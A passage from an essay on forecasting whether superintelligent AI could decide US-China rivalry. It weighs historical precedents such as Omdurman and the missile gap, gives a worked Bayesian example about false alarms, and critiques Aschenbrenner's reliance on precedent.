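The choice of cases also affects the result. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 of its own. The Sudanese state collapsed within about a year. The Sudanese could neither make such weapons nor buy enough of them in time. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive think China could end up in a similar position. At present, China is much more like the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, a great power not far behind the United States, and China already has nuclear weapons.

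A list of well-known forecasts probably makes forecasters look worse than they are, because people remember forecasts selectively. The missile gap is famous because it helped to elect a president, whereas few people have heard of Bush and Conant's accurate estimate.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If China does not attack Taiwan by March 2027, one reason may be that Davidson's warning led the United States and Taiwan to strengthen their defences. But the same explanation could be given for any failed warning, so it is convincing only with evidence that the rival was preparing to act and then changed its mind. That evidence is missing for the missile gap, because the Soviet Union had never built the hundreds of missiles that Americans feared.

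False alarms should make the next alarm less persuasive, but they don't make the danger less likely. Suppose other evidence gives a 10% chance that AI will decide the competition within five years, and prominent people would announce a deadline 90% of the time if that were going to happen and 60% of the time if it were not. An announcement should then raise the estimate only to about 14%. If they would announce one equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

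AI may also differ from all earlier military technologies, such as the dreadnought, because it could design its own successors. If AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI, the speed at which earlier rivals caught up will be a poor guide to how fast rivals can catch up in AI.

But this argument also weakens the case for an early date. Aschenbrenner relies on precedents himself, and he can't reject others just because they count against an early date. If no past case is relevant, there is less evidence both for a long competition and for the claim that a lead of a year or two would end it.
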